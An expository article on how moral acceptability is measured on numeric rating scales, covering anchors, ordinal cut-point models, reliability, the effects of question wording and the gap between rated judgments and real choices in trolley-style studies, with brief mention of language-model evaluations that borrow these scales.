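# Rating Moral Acceptability on Numeric Scales: Anchors, Validity and Comparability Between Studies

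## What a moral acceptability rating is and how it is collected

A moral acceptability rating is a number that records how acceptable someone judges an action to be. The respondent reads a short description of an action or dilemma (a vignette) and picks a point on a scale with ends labelled, for example, "completely unacceptable" and "completely acceptable". Moral psychologists use these ratings, pollsters put similar questions to national samples, and evaluators of artificial intelligence now put them to language models. Ratings are cheap to collect and look precise, but a 5 in one study may not mean the same as a 5 in another. Whether it does depends on the wording of the question, the labels, the respondent and the calculations applied to the ratings.

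In *Hunger Bias or Gut Instinct?*, a study of hunger and moral judgment, Brown, Proulx and Stanton Fraser (2020) asked 154 adults to judge actions described in vignettes. In one vignette, the respondent is a soldier guarding a border checkpoint. A young man with a determined look is approaching fast in a cheap car, and the soldier suspects that he means to bomb the checkpoint and kill everyone inside. Respondents first said whether it was appropriate to shoot him, yes or no. They then answered a rating question: "How morally acceptable or morally unacceptable do you find the proposed action to be?" The scale had seven labelled points, from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 7 ("completely acceptable"). The midpoint, 4, was a neutral "neither", 3 and 5 were "slightly unacceptable" and "slightly acceptable", and 2 and 6 were the moderate degrees. Someone who finds the shooting only just defensible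 would answer 5. The same person might well answer 1 for a matched version of the story, in which the soldier suspects that the man wants to cross the border to work illegally.

A rating item is a question about the moral acceptability of one action, answered by choosing one point on a numeric scale. Anchors are the labels attached to points on the scale, and this use of the term is unrelated to the "anchoring effect" in decision research. Anchor direction refers to whether high numbers mean acceptable or unacceptable, and scale length is the number of answer options.

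### Likert scales and single items

Researchers often call such a question a Likert scale, but the term properly refers to a set of statements whose ratings are added together. The American psychologist Rensis Likert introduced the method in 1932. The overview *Differential Item Functioning Analysis of Likert Scales* describes its standard form, in which the respondent reads several statements on one topic and answers each on an ordered set of options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researcher turns the answers into numbers, reverses the numbers for statements worded the opposite way, and adds them up to get the score. A single question from the scale is a Likert item, and a single question with other labels, such as degrees of acceptability, is a Likert-type item. Most moral studies use Likert-type items.

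Some studies combine several ratings into a scale close to Likert's original. In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) asked 194 Americans to rate six breaches of business ethics from 1, "never acceptable", to 7, "always acceptable". In one, an underpaid executive padded an expense account by about $3,000 a year. The researchers used the six ratings together as one measure of how lenient a person was.

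The ratings form a grid with a row for each respondent and a column for each vignette. The average of a row describes a person, which is what Kahane and colleagues wanted. Pollsters, and evaluators who compare a language model with human judgment, need the average of a column, which describes how a population sees an action. Papers report both as "mean acceptability", and sometimes use the mean of the whole grid. For example, *Genetically-Driven Enhancement of Dopaminergic Transmission Affects Moral Acceptability in Females* (Pellegrini, Palumbo and colleagues, 2017) reports a mean of 2.62 on a scale from 0 to 7 for 200 Italian students and 56 dilemmas. That mean is useful for comparing groups within the study, but it gives no information about any particular dilemma.

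### Who collects ratings, and in what formats

Pellegrini and colleagues were looking for links between dopamine genes and moral judgment. Other researchers use the same kind of item to study other questions. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, asked whether people judge a killing more leniently when they read about it in a foreign language. Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024), in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, asked whether the background story in a vignette matters at all. Laakasuo (2023), in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, compared reactions to the same decision when it was made by a human and by robots that were more or less unsettling.

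These three studies and the study by Kahane and colleagues all included the footbridge dilemma. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and the only way to save them is to push a large stranger off a footbridge onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley. In a milder version, the trolley dilemma, hitting a switch diverts the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

Evaluators of language models have borrowed both the vignettes and the scales. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) adapted a seven-point acceptability scale from human studies, defined every number on it, and had seven models rate each situation in neutral, positive and negative emotional versions. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) uses only wrongness ratings from two models as its data. *Do large language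 models rank moral values?* (2026) starts from vignettes that an online panel had rated for wrongness on a five-point scale. In one block, the ratings run from 3.7 for a professor who gives a student a bad grade out of dislike to 2.8 for an American ambassador who jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans.

Ratings also serve as a check on cruder yes-or-no questions, which safety evaluations often use to ask a model whether an action is acceptable. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) had ten models rate the two opposed courses of action in each of twenty dilemmas, on scales of 0–10 and 0–100, to measure the models' stances without relying on the words "yes" and "no".

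The table sets out some of the formats in use.

| Source | What the respondent rates | Range | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | How morally acceptable or unacceptable the proposed action is | 1–7 | All seven points, from "completely unacceptable" through "neither" to "completely acceptable" |
| Pellegrini and colleagues | Moral acceptability of the proposed action | 0–7 | 0 "not at all acceptable", 7 "completely acceptable" |
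| Carron and colleagues | How appropriate it is "for you to" do it | 1–6 | 1 "not at all", 6 "definitely" |
| Kahane and colleagues | Acceptability of someone's behaviour | 1–7 | 1 "never acceptable", 7 "always acceptable" |
| Geipel and colleagues | Moral permissibility of the proposed action | 1–7 | 1 "forbidden", 4 "permissible", 7 "obligatory" |
| Vignette studies with agreement items | Agreement that the act was wrong | 1–9 | 1 "strongly disagree", 5 "neither agree nor disagree", 9 "strongly agree" |
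| Laakasuo | How moral the agent's decision was | 1–7 | 1 "very immoral", 7 "very moral" |

The same number means different things in different rows. A 4 is the neutral answer on the scale used by Brown and colleagues, but on the one used by Geipel and colleagues it means the act is clearly permissible. Carron and colleagues chose an even number of points so that respondents could not choose a midpoint. The agreement item runs in the opposite direction, so a high number means the respondent condemns the act.

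How a reader interprets a mean rating depends on the scale's labels. Geipel and colleagues asked Chinese students about the trolley dilemma using both a yes/no question on permissibility and their seven-point scale. About 57% said yes, and the mean rating was 3.61, slightly below "permissible". With the labels Brown and colleagues used, a reader would take 3.61 for mild disapproval.

Part of the difference is whether the scale is unipolar or bipolar. A unipolar scale runs from none to much of one quality, as from "not at all acceptable" to "completely acceptable". A bipolar scale runs between two opposites through a neutral point, as from "very immoral" to "very moral". The slider in *Value Entanglement* (2026) marks the two poles with negative and positive numbers, from −10 for the most morally wrong action possible to +10 for the most virtuous. The lowest point of a unipolar acceptability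 scale means only that the act is not at all acceptable and does not show how bad the act is. The scale of Geipel and colleagues fits neither type well, because its upper half adds a duty to the permission, and an obligatory act is no more permissible than a merely permissible one.

### What the numbers can bear

Ratings on an acceptability scale have an order, so a 6 expresses more acceptance than a 5. Data with a known order but unknown distances between values are ordinal. In interval data, equal steps in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured, as with degrees Celsius. Averaging ratings assumes that they are interval data. For the checkpoint vignette, this means assuming that moving from "completely unacceptable" to "moderately unacceptable" is as large a change of mind as moving from "neither" to "slightly acceptable", which the response format does not guarantee.

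Researchers average ratings even though the answers are ordinal. Liddell and Kruschke's *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018) surveyed three psychology journals and found that every article that analysed ordinal Likert data had treated it as interval data, which can create false differences and hide real ones.

An alternative is to model how a judgment turns into a number. The model assumes that behind each rating lies an underlying judgment, a graded evaluation that can take any value, and that the respondent divides this continuum into stretches, one for each answer. The borders between them are the cut-points, which statisticians also call thresholds. A seven-point scale has six of them, τ₁ to τ₆, since, as the online tutorial *A latent variable model* notes, there is always one fewer than there are answers. Let μ be the average underlying judgment of an action in some population,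 and let individual judgments vary around μ in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The 1 is a convention, because an underlying judgment has no natural unit. Then

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ − μ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The probability of one particular answer is the difference between two neighbouring values:

P(rating = k) = Φ(τₖ − μ) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − μ)

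For the lowest answer the second term is zero, and for the highest the first term is one.

Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial on ordinal statistics, illustrate this with a question from the 2006 General Social Survey, a large American poll, on whether the government should fund stem-cell research. Respondents could answer "definitely not fund", "probably not fund", "probably fund" or "definitely fund". If μ is 0 and the cut-points on either side of "probably not fund" are −1 and 1, the model gives that answer a probability of .84 − .16 = .68.

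Those cut-points are invented, but real ones can be estimated from the poll's data. Of the 272 respondents with moderate religious beliefs, 25 answered "definitely not", 41 "probably not", 135 "probably" and 71 "definitely". Setting this group's average at 0 and applying the formula in reverse puts the three cut-points at about −1.33, −0.70 and 0.64. "Probably fund" then covers 1.34 units of opinion and "probably not fund" only 0.63, even though the codes 1, 2, 3 and 4 are evenly spaced.

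### One judgment, two ratings

Cut-points can also differ between people. Suppose Ada and Ben both judge an act to be at 0.4 on the underlying continuum, and rate it on the seven-point labelled scale of Brown and colleagues. Ada uses "neither acceptable nor unacceptable" for anything from −0.3 to 0.5, but Ben uses it only up to 0.2, where his "slightly acceptable" begins. Ada therefore answers 4 and Ben answers 5, even though they have no moral disagreement.

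Whole populations can differ in the same way. Take two with the same μ of 0.4, one with Ada's cut-points and one with Ben's, and let the other five cut-points be −1.5, −0.9, −0.3, 1.1 and 1.7 in both. The formula then gives these results:

| | Share answering 4 | Share answering 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's cut-points | 30% | 22% | 4.43 |
| Ben's cut-points | 18% | 34% | 4.55 |

With large enough samples, a researcher would find the gap in means statistically significant and might report it as a difference in moral attitudes.

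The formula contains only the difference τₖ − μ, so lowering every cut-point by half a unit changes the ratings in exactly the same way as raising μ by half a unit. We therefore cannot tell a more lenient judgment from a more lenient use of the scale using ratings of one item. Bürkner and Vuorre likewise note that the thresholds and a separate intercept cannot both be identified from the data.

Comparing answers to several items can help show whether μ or the cut-point has moved. A yes/no question is the simplest case of the model, with a single cut-point. In a study by Geipel and colleagues, 9.7% of the Chinese students who read the footbridge dilemma in Chinese said that pushing the man was permissible, compared with 22.2% of those who read it in English. In the model, the distance between μ and the cut-point shrank from 1.30 to 0.77, or by about half a unit. The push may have seemed less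 bad in English. A general readiness to say yes in a foreign language does not explain the result well on its own, because the same shift should have raised approval in the trolley dilemma from 56.5% to about 76%, but approval was 56.7%. The cut-point could still have changed for the footbridge dilemma alone.

The cut-point model assumes that all the answers lie on a single dimension, which may not be true of a scale from "forbidden" to "obligatory". It also fixes the spread of judgments at 1, although one group may be more divided than another. Bürkner and Vuorre describe other ordinal models, including one for outcomes that people reach in stages, such as years of marriage before a divorce. The cut-point model is the natural choice for acceptability ratings, since a respondent plausibly forms one evaluation and then picks the label that fits it. *Monsters and Mixtures*, an online companion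 to Richard McElreath's statistics textbook, applies it to a well-known set of trolley ratings.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated measurement gives the same result. Researchers can ask the same people again after some weeks, or they can check whether several items meant to measure one thing agree with each other. The usual index for the second method is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with equal variances and an average correlation r between them,

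α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Kahane and colleagues report an alpha of .70 for their six business items. This implies an average correlation between items of only .28, so a person's answer about the padded expense account only weakly predicts their answer about another breach. Adding up the six answers gives a tolerable measure even though each answer is a poor one by itself. This was the purpose of Likert's method, and a study with a single item lacks this advantage.

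Laakasuo reports a higher figure, .83 for four vignettes, which implies an average correlation of about .55 between vignettes. The study's design probably explains some of that correlation. Each participant saw either only decisions to sacrifice one person for several or only refusals to do so, and the two kinds of decision received very different ratings. This gap between the groups raises the correlation between vignettes even if individuals are no more consistent.

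Alpha measures how well the items distinguish one person from another (the rows of the grid). It doesn't measure how precise the mean rating of each action is (the columns). That mean can be quite precise even when the item is poor at ranking individuals, because respondents' quirks partly cancel when many ratings are averaged. The precision of the mean is what matters for comparing actions, or for comparing a language model with a human average. For example, the 62 students who rated the footbridge push in Chinese gave it a mean of 1.44 out of 7, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.21 to 1.74.

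Validity is how far the rating measures the moral judgment it is taken to measure, and a reliable rating can still lack it. Kahane and colleagues tested psychologists' long-standing interpretation of approval of the push off the footbridge as a sign of concern for the greater good. Participants who endorsed such killings also rated them as less wrong (r = −.68), so answers to the yes/no question and the five-point wrongness scale were fairly consistent. But endorsement was also correlated with higher scores for psychopathic traits (r = .29) and with more lenient ratings of the business breaches (r = .25), which benefit only the offender. These last two correlations are modest, and some participants may really have been weighing five lives against one. Still, they are evidence against inferring a respondent's reasons from a high acceptability rating.

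## What the question asks: acceptable, wrong, permitted, blameworthy or "would you do it"

Moral psychologists have asked whether pushing someone off the footbridge is acceptable, wrong, forbidden, inappropriate or blameworthy, and whether the respondent would do it. They often compare the results as if everyone had answered the same question. If the moral words are interchangeable, a reader can reverse a mean wrongness rating and compare it with a mean acceptability rating from another study. If they are not, the difference in wording can hide a real difference in judgment between the two groups of respondents, or create the appearance of one.

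### Changing the adjective

In an experiment published in 2010, researchers recruited 845 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 740 after removing incomplete and careless responses. Each person read 15 vignettes and rated their agreement with a condemning statement about each, such as "turning the train was wrong", on a nine-point scale. The researchers assigned each person one adjective ("wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy") for all 15 vignettes, and put "morally" in front of it for half the participants.

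The adjective made a small difference. Average agreement across all the vignettes was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The largest gap, 0.36 points, is 4.5% of the distance from 1 to 9. The choice of adjective accounted for 1.9% of the variation in ratings (generalized eta-squared = .019). Adding "morally" lowered average condemnation from 5.76 to 5.57.

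In these averages, the word mattered for some types of act but not for others. The researchers found no effect of wording for lying, for drunk driving, or for a pair of vignettes about taking money from a lost wallet and having sex in public. For taboo acts without a victim, such as incest between siblings, "blameworthy" had a mean rating of 5.60, compared with 6.17 for "wrong" and 6.31 for "inappropriate". Two vignettes about sloppy eating, alone and in public, scored about 4 for "wrong" and "inappropriate" and about 3.4 for "forbidden" and "blameworthy". Adding "morally" also had its clearest effect on the sloppy eating vignettes, lowering the mean from 4.09 to 3.37. In the trolley vignettes, the order of presentation affected ratings more than the choice of adjective did.

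The researchers concluded that studies that use different words can be compared. They argued that if each word called on a separate kind of judgment, the ratings should diverge, and their sample was large enough to detect even small differences. They also pointed out that the wording effects never moved a mean across the midpoint. For example, people on average agreed that incest was both wrong and blameworthy, but they agreed more strongly that it was wrong.

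This supports comparisons of direction, such as whether people in two studies both condemn an act, more than comparisons of size. Means of 6.3 and 5.6 both lie above the midpoint, but a gap of 0.7 between two countries would count as a finding. The researchers also noted this limit and advised using similar terms wherever the strength of the judgment matters.

All four adjectives were also terms of condemnation, unlike "acceptable". Survey questions with opposite wordings do not always produce equivalent answers. For example, people are reluctant to "forbid" something that they will readily "not allow". The experiment therefore cannot show how ratings of acceptability would correspond to ratings of wrongness.

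### Six questions side by side

A 2017 experiment did include "unacceptable" and came to the opposite conclusion. Each of the 660 participants, again recruited through Mechanical Turk, answered six questions about the same dilemmas on seven-point scales: how wrong, blameworthy, impermissible and unacceptable the act was, whether the agent should do it, and whether it was the best action. In every dilemma the agent could commit a fairly small wrong to prevent a larger harm. The researchers also varied whether the act was legal, carried four years in jail, or was described without mentioning legal consequences. They coded all six answers so that a high number meant condemnation.

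"Should" and "best action" produced harsher ratings than the other four terms. The researchers suggested that these words highlight the cold calculation behind the sacrifice, and that respondents condemn it to avoid looking callous. A simpler explanation is that someone who thinks both courses of action are acceptable will deny that the agent *should* make the sacrifice, and the coding counts this denial as condemnation. "Should" is a stricter standard than "acceptable", so the ratings would differ somewhat even if respondents didn't care how they looked.

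Legal status affected all six answers. In the analysis by participant, the mean rating was 4.37 when the act was illegal, 3.90 when the text did not mention the law and 3.35 when the act was legal. The effect was largest for "impermissible", with an eta-squared of .031 against .015 to .018 for the other terms. The researchers took this as evidence that a question about permissibility partly measures what people think the law allows.

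The evidence for that last claim is fragile. The researchers analysed their data twice, once grouping the ratings by participant and once by dilemma. In the second analysis, the best model contained legal status alone, and the law's extra effect on "impermissible" ratings was no longer significant, although "should" and "best action" still drew harsher ratings. The analysis by dilemma helps show whether a result would hold for other stories, and the study used only five basic stories.

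Some of the published figures also conflict. In the analysis by dilemma, the mean for the version without legal information is 3.93 in one comparison and 4.09 in another. The AIC and the BIC, two standard measures of model fit, lead to different conclusions about whether the effect of the law depends on the word. The paper also appears to have swapped their labels, because with this many ratings a model's BIC must be larger than its AIC, but the paper reports it as smaller.

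The 2010 experiment showed each respondent only one moral word, as most studies do, so its small gaps are the better guide to how much wording changes published means. A respondent who sees six questions in a row notices the contrast and may assume that the researcher wants six different answers, which exaggerates the differences. But showing only one word can hide a difference, because someone asked only about blame may set the cut-points to suit that word and spread the 15 vignettes over the scale much as someone else does for wrongness. On balance, the common terms of condemnation give similar averages for most harmful acts, but "should" and "best" do not belong in that group.

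### Equal averages with different causes

Even when two words get the same average rating, the ratings may depend on different facts. Cushman (2008) opens *Crime and punishment* with two drunk drivers. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts. The other hits a child and faces two and a half to fifteen years in prison. Both seem to have behaved equally wrongly, but few people would punish them equally.

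To separate the effects of desire, belief and outcome, Cushman wrote eight stories and varied all three factors in each, which gave eight versions of every story. In one story, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or does not, she either believes that the heat will reach it or does not, and the hand either gets burned or escapes because the partner happens to let go. Each participant saw all eight stories, each in a different version, and answered one type of question, with 160 participants per question.

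The table gives the share of the variation between versions of a story that each fact explained.

| Question | Agent's belief | Agent's desire | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should the agent be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

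Judgments of wrongness and permissibility depend almost entirely on the agent's mental state, while judgments of blame and punishment also depend on what happened. Blame therefore follows intention less closely than wrongness does. The 2017 paper on six moral terms cites Cushman for the opposite claim, so readers may see the finding reported backwards.

Average ratings of wrongness and blame did not differ significantly, but the two diverged in particular cases. A failed attempt to do harm reduced blame more than wrongness, and an accident increased blame more than wrongness. A researcher who compared only the averages would have missed these differences and taken the words for synonyms.

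Cushman explained the pattern by two separate processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, which contributes to their judgments of blame and punishment. In the other, they start from the action and consider the agent's mental state, which determines how wrong they judge the action to be.

A further experiment tested an odd prediction of this account. Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails, but the partner then picks up another piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. Jenny's intention and action are the same as in the version where nobody gets hurt, but participants gave markedly lower ratings of blame and punishment when the partner was burned by the other piece. Wrongness ratings fell only slightly. On Cushman's account, people who see a harm look for its cause, and they blame Jenny less because she didn't cause the burn. If nobody is hurt, they don't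 look for a cause and instead judge her by her bad intention.

Questions about punishment showed the same sensitivity to outcomes as questions about blame. This suggests that the effect does not arise only because "blame" can mean mere causation, as when we blame the rain for a cancelled picnic. The evidence comes from only eight stories and from volunteers on a website, but a recent review by Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, also concludes that people give priority to the agent's mind when judging wrongness. Kupfer et al. add that people may infer the agent's intentions from the outcome. Cushman's stories stated what Jenny believed and wanted, but where a vignette leaves this open, a bad outcome could raise even a wrongness rating by leading readers to infer a worse state of mind.

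The 2010 experiment included a similar test, in which participants read about a drunk driver who runs a light and kills a pedestrian, narrowly misses one, or meets nobody. Whether the statements used "wrong" or "blameworthy" made no detectable difference. This may be because participants read all three versions together and could see that only luck separated them, whereas Cushman's participants saw each story once. The wording may also have mattered, since the 2010 statements applied the adjective to the act, while Cushman asked how much blame the *agent* deserved.

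### Asking how right or how wrong

Researchers who reverse a wrongness scale to compare it with an acceptability scale assume that right and wrong are opposite ends of a single dimension. The psychologist Douglas Navarick had participants rate how "morally right" and how "morally wrong" sacrificial killings were on separate scales. The people saved were strangers, cousins or the participant's own children, and the person killed was a firefighter or a bank robber.

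Changing the people saved in the story moved the ratings of "right" more, and changing the victim moved the ratings of "wrong" more. The scales are therefore not opposites, because each change would then have moved both by the same amount in opposite directions. Navarick's explanation is that "right" brings to mind what people ought to do and directs attention to those who would benefit, while "wrong" brings to mind what they must not do and directs attention to the victim.

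Researchers will therefore tend to find that family ties matter a great deal if they ask how right the killing is, and that the victim's character matters a great deal if they ask the same people how wrong it is. Reversing the numbers cannot correct for this, because the size of the distortion depends on the story. Brown and colleagues put both "acceptable" and "unacceptable" in their question, which might balance the respondent's attention, but results from separate "right" and "wrong" scales cannot show whether it does.

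### Judging an act and choosing it

The question "would you do it?" asks people to predict their own behavior, and many studies of moral judgment have used it in place of a question with a moral word. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) had 240 students answer yes or no after each dilemma, first to "Is it acceptable to…?" and then to "Would you…?" The average probability of a yes to the sacrifice was .43 for acceptability and .51 for choice. In dilemmas without moral content, it was .89 for both questions, so a general tendency to say yes to "Would you…?" does not explain the gap.

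Tassy and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that participants generally accept doing things they have judged unacceptable. The gap of eight percentage points shows only that at least about one pair of answers in twelve combined "not acceptable" with "I would do it". There may be more such pairs, offset by pairs of the opposite kind, but we can't tell from the averages.

The gap also changed direction with the victim. When the victim was a stranger, 50% found the sacrifice acceptable and 58% would have carried it out. When the victim was a parent, sibling or child, 38% found it acceptable and 30% would have carried it out. (The published article swaps the captions of the two tables with these results, but the version letters show which is which.) The odds of a yes were about 1.6 times as high for a stranger as for a close relative when the question was about acceptability,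 and about 3.2 times as high when it was about choice. The number of people saved had the same modest effect on both answers, although the article's abstract says it had none.

Carron and colleagues also studied French students and also asked about judgment first. On their six-point scale, the mean was lower for whether the respondent would make the sacrifice (2.29) than for how appropriate it was (2.61), even though all the victims were strangers. All three of their dilemmas involved killing with physical contact or personal force, which people may be especially unwilling to imagine doing themselves. No fixed correction can turn "would you" answers into acceptability ratings, because even which of the two is higher depends on the dilemma.

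Details of a dilemma can also change what people say they would do without changing how they judge the act. When Carron and colleagues added the usual background story to the bare question, participants became more willing to make the sacrifice but did not find it more appropriate. This was partly because the story made the sacrifice seem more likely to work. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* similarly reports that, in a medical triage dilemma, a more plausible plan increased willingness to act but had no significant effect on moral judgment. This makes sense, because someone deciding whether to act has to consider whether the plan will work, while someone judging the act can assume the stated outcome.

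Whether a study asks "would you do it" or "is it acceptable" may also affect which people appear "utilitarian", meaning willing to sacrifice one person to save several. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students answered both questions about ten moral dilemmas. Students with stronger psychopathic traits said more often that they would make the sacrifice, but not that it was acceptable. The second finding is doubtful, because when 208 students rated how morally appropriate such sacrifices are in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018), their ratings did correlate with psychopathic traits (r = .24). The smaller study may have missed a weak relationship.

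A study can use a graded scale without asking a moral question. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) revised 46 dilemmas from earlier research as a standard set and translated them into six languages. Each dilemma ends with a question of the form "Do you [action] so that…?", answered on a scale. Christensen and colleagues treat the answers as moral judgments and chose a scale to capture how torn respondents feel. The ratings look like acceptability ratings, but they express an inclination to act.

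### From the rating to real behaviour

If acceptability ratings can differ from what people predict they would do, they may also differ from what people actually do. Bostyn et al. tested this with mice. Students first rated ten hypothetical sacrifices from 1 ("absolutely inappropriate") to 5 ("absolutely appropriate"). A week or two later, 192 of them came one at a time to a laboratory with an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students rated the same ten sacrifices, then read a description of the situation and said whether they would press the button.

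In the laboratory, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only imagined the choice said they would. The appropriateness ratings predicted the imagined choice, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no relationship. For the real choice, the odds ratio was 1.35 and not statistically significant. Still, students who had rated sacrifice as more appropriate felt less doubt and discomfort about the real decision, and those among them who pressed the button did so sooner.

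The study drew several objections. Two critics noted that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ significantly, and a direct test found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this in their reply and said the study had been far too small for that test.

The students had also rated how appropriate it was *not* to make each sacrifice. Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data by subtracting one rating from the other, since the real decision was a choice between two options. The odds ratio for the real choice rose to 1.56 (p = .077), and the data no longer favoured the conclusion that there was no relationship. Bostyn and Roets replied that the subtraction assumes equal variance in the two sets of ratings, which a test ruled out. A weak link between ratings and behaviour therefore remains possible,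 but there is little reason to expect a strong one.

The most important objection for acceptability ratings, made by Colman, Gold and Pulford in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, is that the students never gave a moral judgment of the mouse dilemma itself. They rated other situations, mostly killings of people, so a weak correlation could reflect the difference between those killings and shocks to mice as much as the difference between judging and acting. The students also reported being, on average, 55% certain that no shock would come, although excluding those who were completely certain did not change the results.

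*Do as I say, don't do as I do* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2015) came closer to the needed comparison by collecting both judgments and actions in the same real situation. Participants watched an animated threat on screen. If they did nothing, five children in a Ugandan orphanage would lose a meal. They could make one other child lose a meal instead, either by clicking a switch or, in a version modelled on the footbridge dilemma, by dragging that child's photo into the path of the threat. As in hypothetical studies, more people judged it permissible to click the switch than to drag the photo. The share who actually intervened did not differ significantly between the two versions, though, as Colman and colleagues note, this does not prove that the shares were equal. Judgments that the act was right were still related to what people did.

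People can underestimate or overestimate how likely they are to act. In the mouse study, fewer people said they would intervene than actually did. Colman and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment with the Ugandan meals, more people predicted that they would click than did. Among British participants, 91% predicted it and 80% clicked; among Chinese participants, 73% and 49%. The tasks differ in many ways, including the victims and the kind of harm, so neither result gives a general correction for such predictions.

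In the largest test, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether two people working with the experimenters would receive a real, painful shock or whether a third would receive one instead. Answers to traditional dilemmas predicted these decisions "moderately", according to the abstract, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in an essay for general readers, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. When participants faced the same choice again, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain fairly. That reason depended on the earlier choice, so a rating of a single act in isolation could not have captured it.

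Acceptability ratings can still be valid measures of moral judgment despite these findings. People can sincerely judge an act wrong and still do it, and Colman and colleagues point out that what people think permissible is only one of the things they consider when they act. Plunkett and Greene add that dilemmas are most useful for comparing cases, such as the switch and the footbridge, and were not designed to predict what an individual will do. The behavioural studies do show that a mean acceptability of 5 out of 7 should not be treated as an estimate of how many people would do the act.

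### What "acceptable" leaves open

The word "acceptable" covers acts we barely tolerate, acts we don't object to and acts we admire. Drinking a glass of water and rescuing a stranger from a fire are both completely acceptable, so a scale that ends at "completely acceptable" cannot separate them. Lower on the scale, one respondent may give the border guard's shot at the suspected bomber a 5 because they consider it a terrible act with a sufficient excuse, and another because they consider it routine duty but have a small doubt about it. A second question about whether the guard *should* shoot would help distinguish these two views.

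"Acceptable" can also mean legally, morally or socially acceptable. In the 2017 experiment, ratings of "unacceptable" changed with the legal status of the act, about as much as ratings of blame did. Condemnation of sloppy eating fell by 0.7 points when the 2010 statements included "morally", which suggests that without it some respondents were judging manners. Adding "morally" to the question is an easy precaution, but respondents may still consider the law, and some may think that breaking it is itself immoral. If the study is not about legality, the vignette can state that the act is legal.

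Finally, it is unclear what the respondent is evaluating. Suppose Jenny is welding, has no idea the heat will travel, and burns her partner's hand. One person may rate her welding acceptable because she could not have known, and another may rate it unacceptable because someone got hurt. Cushman's results suggest that acceptability ratings, like permissibility ratings, would depend mainly on Jenny's beliefs and little on the injury. But this is an inference from permissibility, since Cushman did not ask how acceptable her behaviour was.

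## How labels, endpoints and midpoints change the answer

Two studies can use the same moral word and the same vignette and still get different numbers because their scales have different labels. Sometimes a new label only moves the boundary between two answers, so people with the same judgment pick a neighbouring answer. Respondents also sometimes treat the labels as a clue to what the researcher wants to know and answer a different question, which no arithmetic on the ratings can correct. Most experiments on labels concern success in life, politicians or climate change, so applying their results to moral acts takes some guesswork.

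### End labels

"Completely acceptable" is a stricter standard than "very acceptable", so fewer people should choose it. In the cut-point model, the stronger label raises the highest cut-point. Suppose a weaker top label lowered the highest of Ada's cut-points on the seven-point scale from 1.7 to 1.4. For an act that most people accept, with an average underlying judgment of 1.5, the share answering 7 would rise from 42% to 54% and the mean rating would rise by 0.12. For an act that most people condemn, with an average of −1, fewer than 1% would answer 7 under either label and the mean rating would hardly move. The weaker label would therefore widen the gap between the two acts, so adding or subtracting a constant could not correct for the difference in labels.

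This assumes that the other cut-points stay where they were. Respondents may instead treat the two end labels as the limits of a range and spread their answers across it. A stronger word at one end could then shift all the cut-points.

The evidence that end labels matter comes from survey and marketing research. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) cites earlier studies in which the wording of the end labels changed the distribution of answers. In marketing, Pollack, Friedman and Presby (1990) found that a scale from "terrible" to "superior" gave different results from one from "very bad" to "very good". Respondents seem to avoid extreme words.

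Read literally, the end labels "never acceptable" and "always acceptable" refer to how often an act is acceptable, while "not at all acceptable" and "completely acceptable" refer to how acceptable it is. Kahane and colleagues had people rate breaches of business ethics with the first pair, and some international polls use "never justifiable" and "always justifiable". Someone who thinks padding an expense account is a minor wrong that nothing can excuse should rate it 1, "never acceptable". The same person may think killing is among the gravest wrongs but justified in self-defence, and so rate it 2 or 3. On a scale of degree, they would probably rate killing as the less acceptable of the two. This argument rests only on the meaning of the words. Kahane and colleagues did not test it, since they used only one set of labels.

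"Always" is also hard to interpret when the item describes a single event. The executive in the vignette padded one expense account, so "always acceptable" must refer to similar acts, and each respondent decides which acts count as similar. One may think of padding by underpaid employees, another of padding by anyone who files expenses.

Scales also differ in their top endpoint. *It's not right but it's permitted*, the 2017 experiment with six moral terms, describes typical scales as running from harsh condemnation "to absolution or even praise". Drinking a glass of water is completely acceptable, but it belongs only at the midpoint of Laakasuo's scale, which ends at "very moral".

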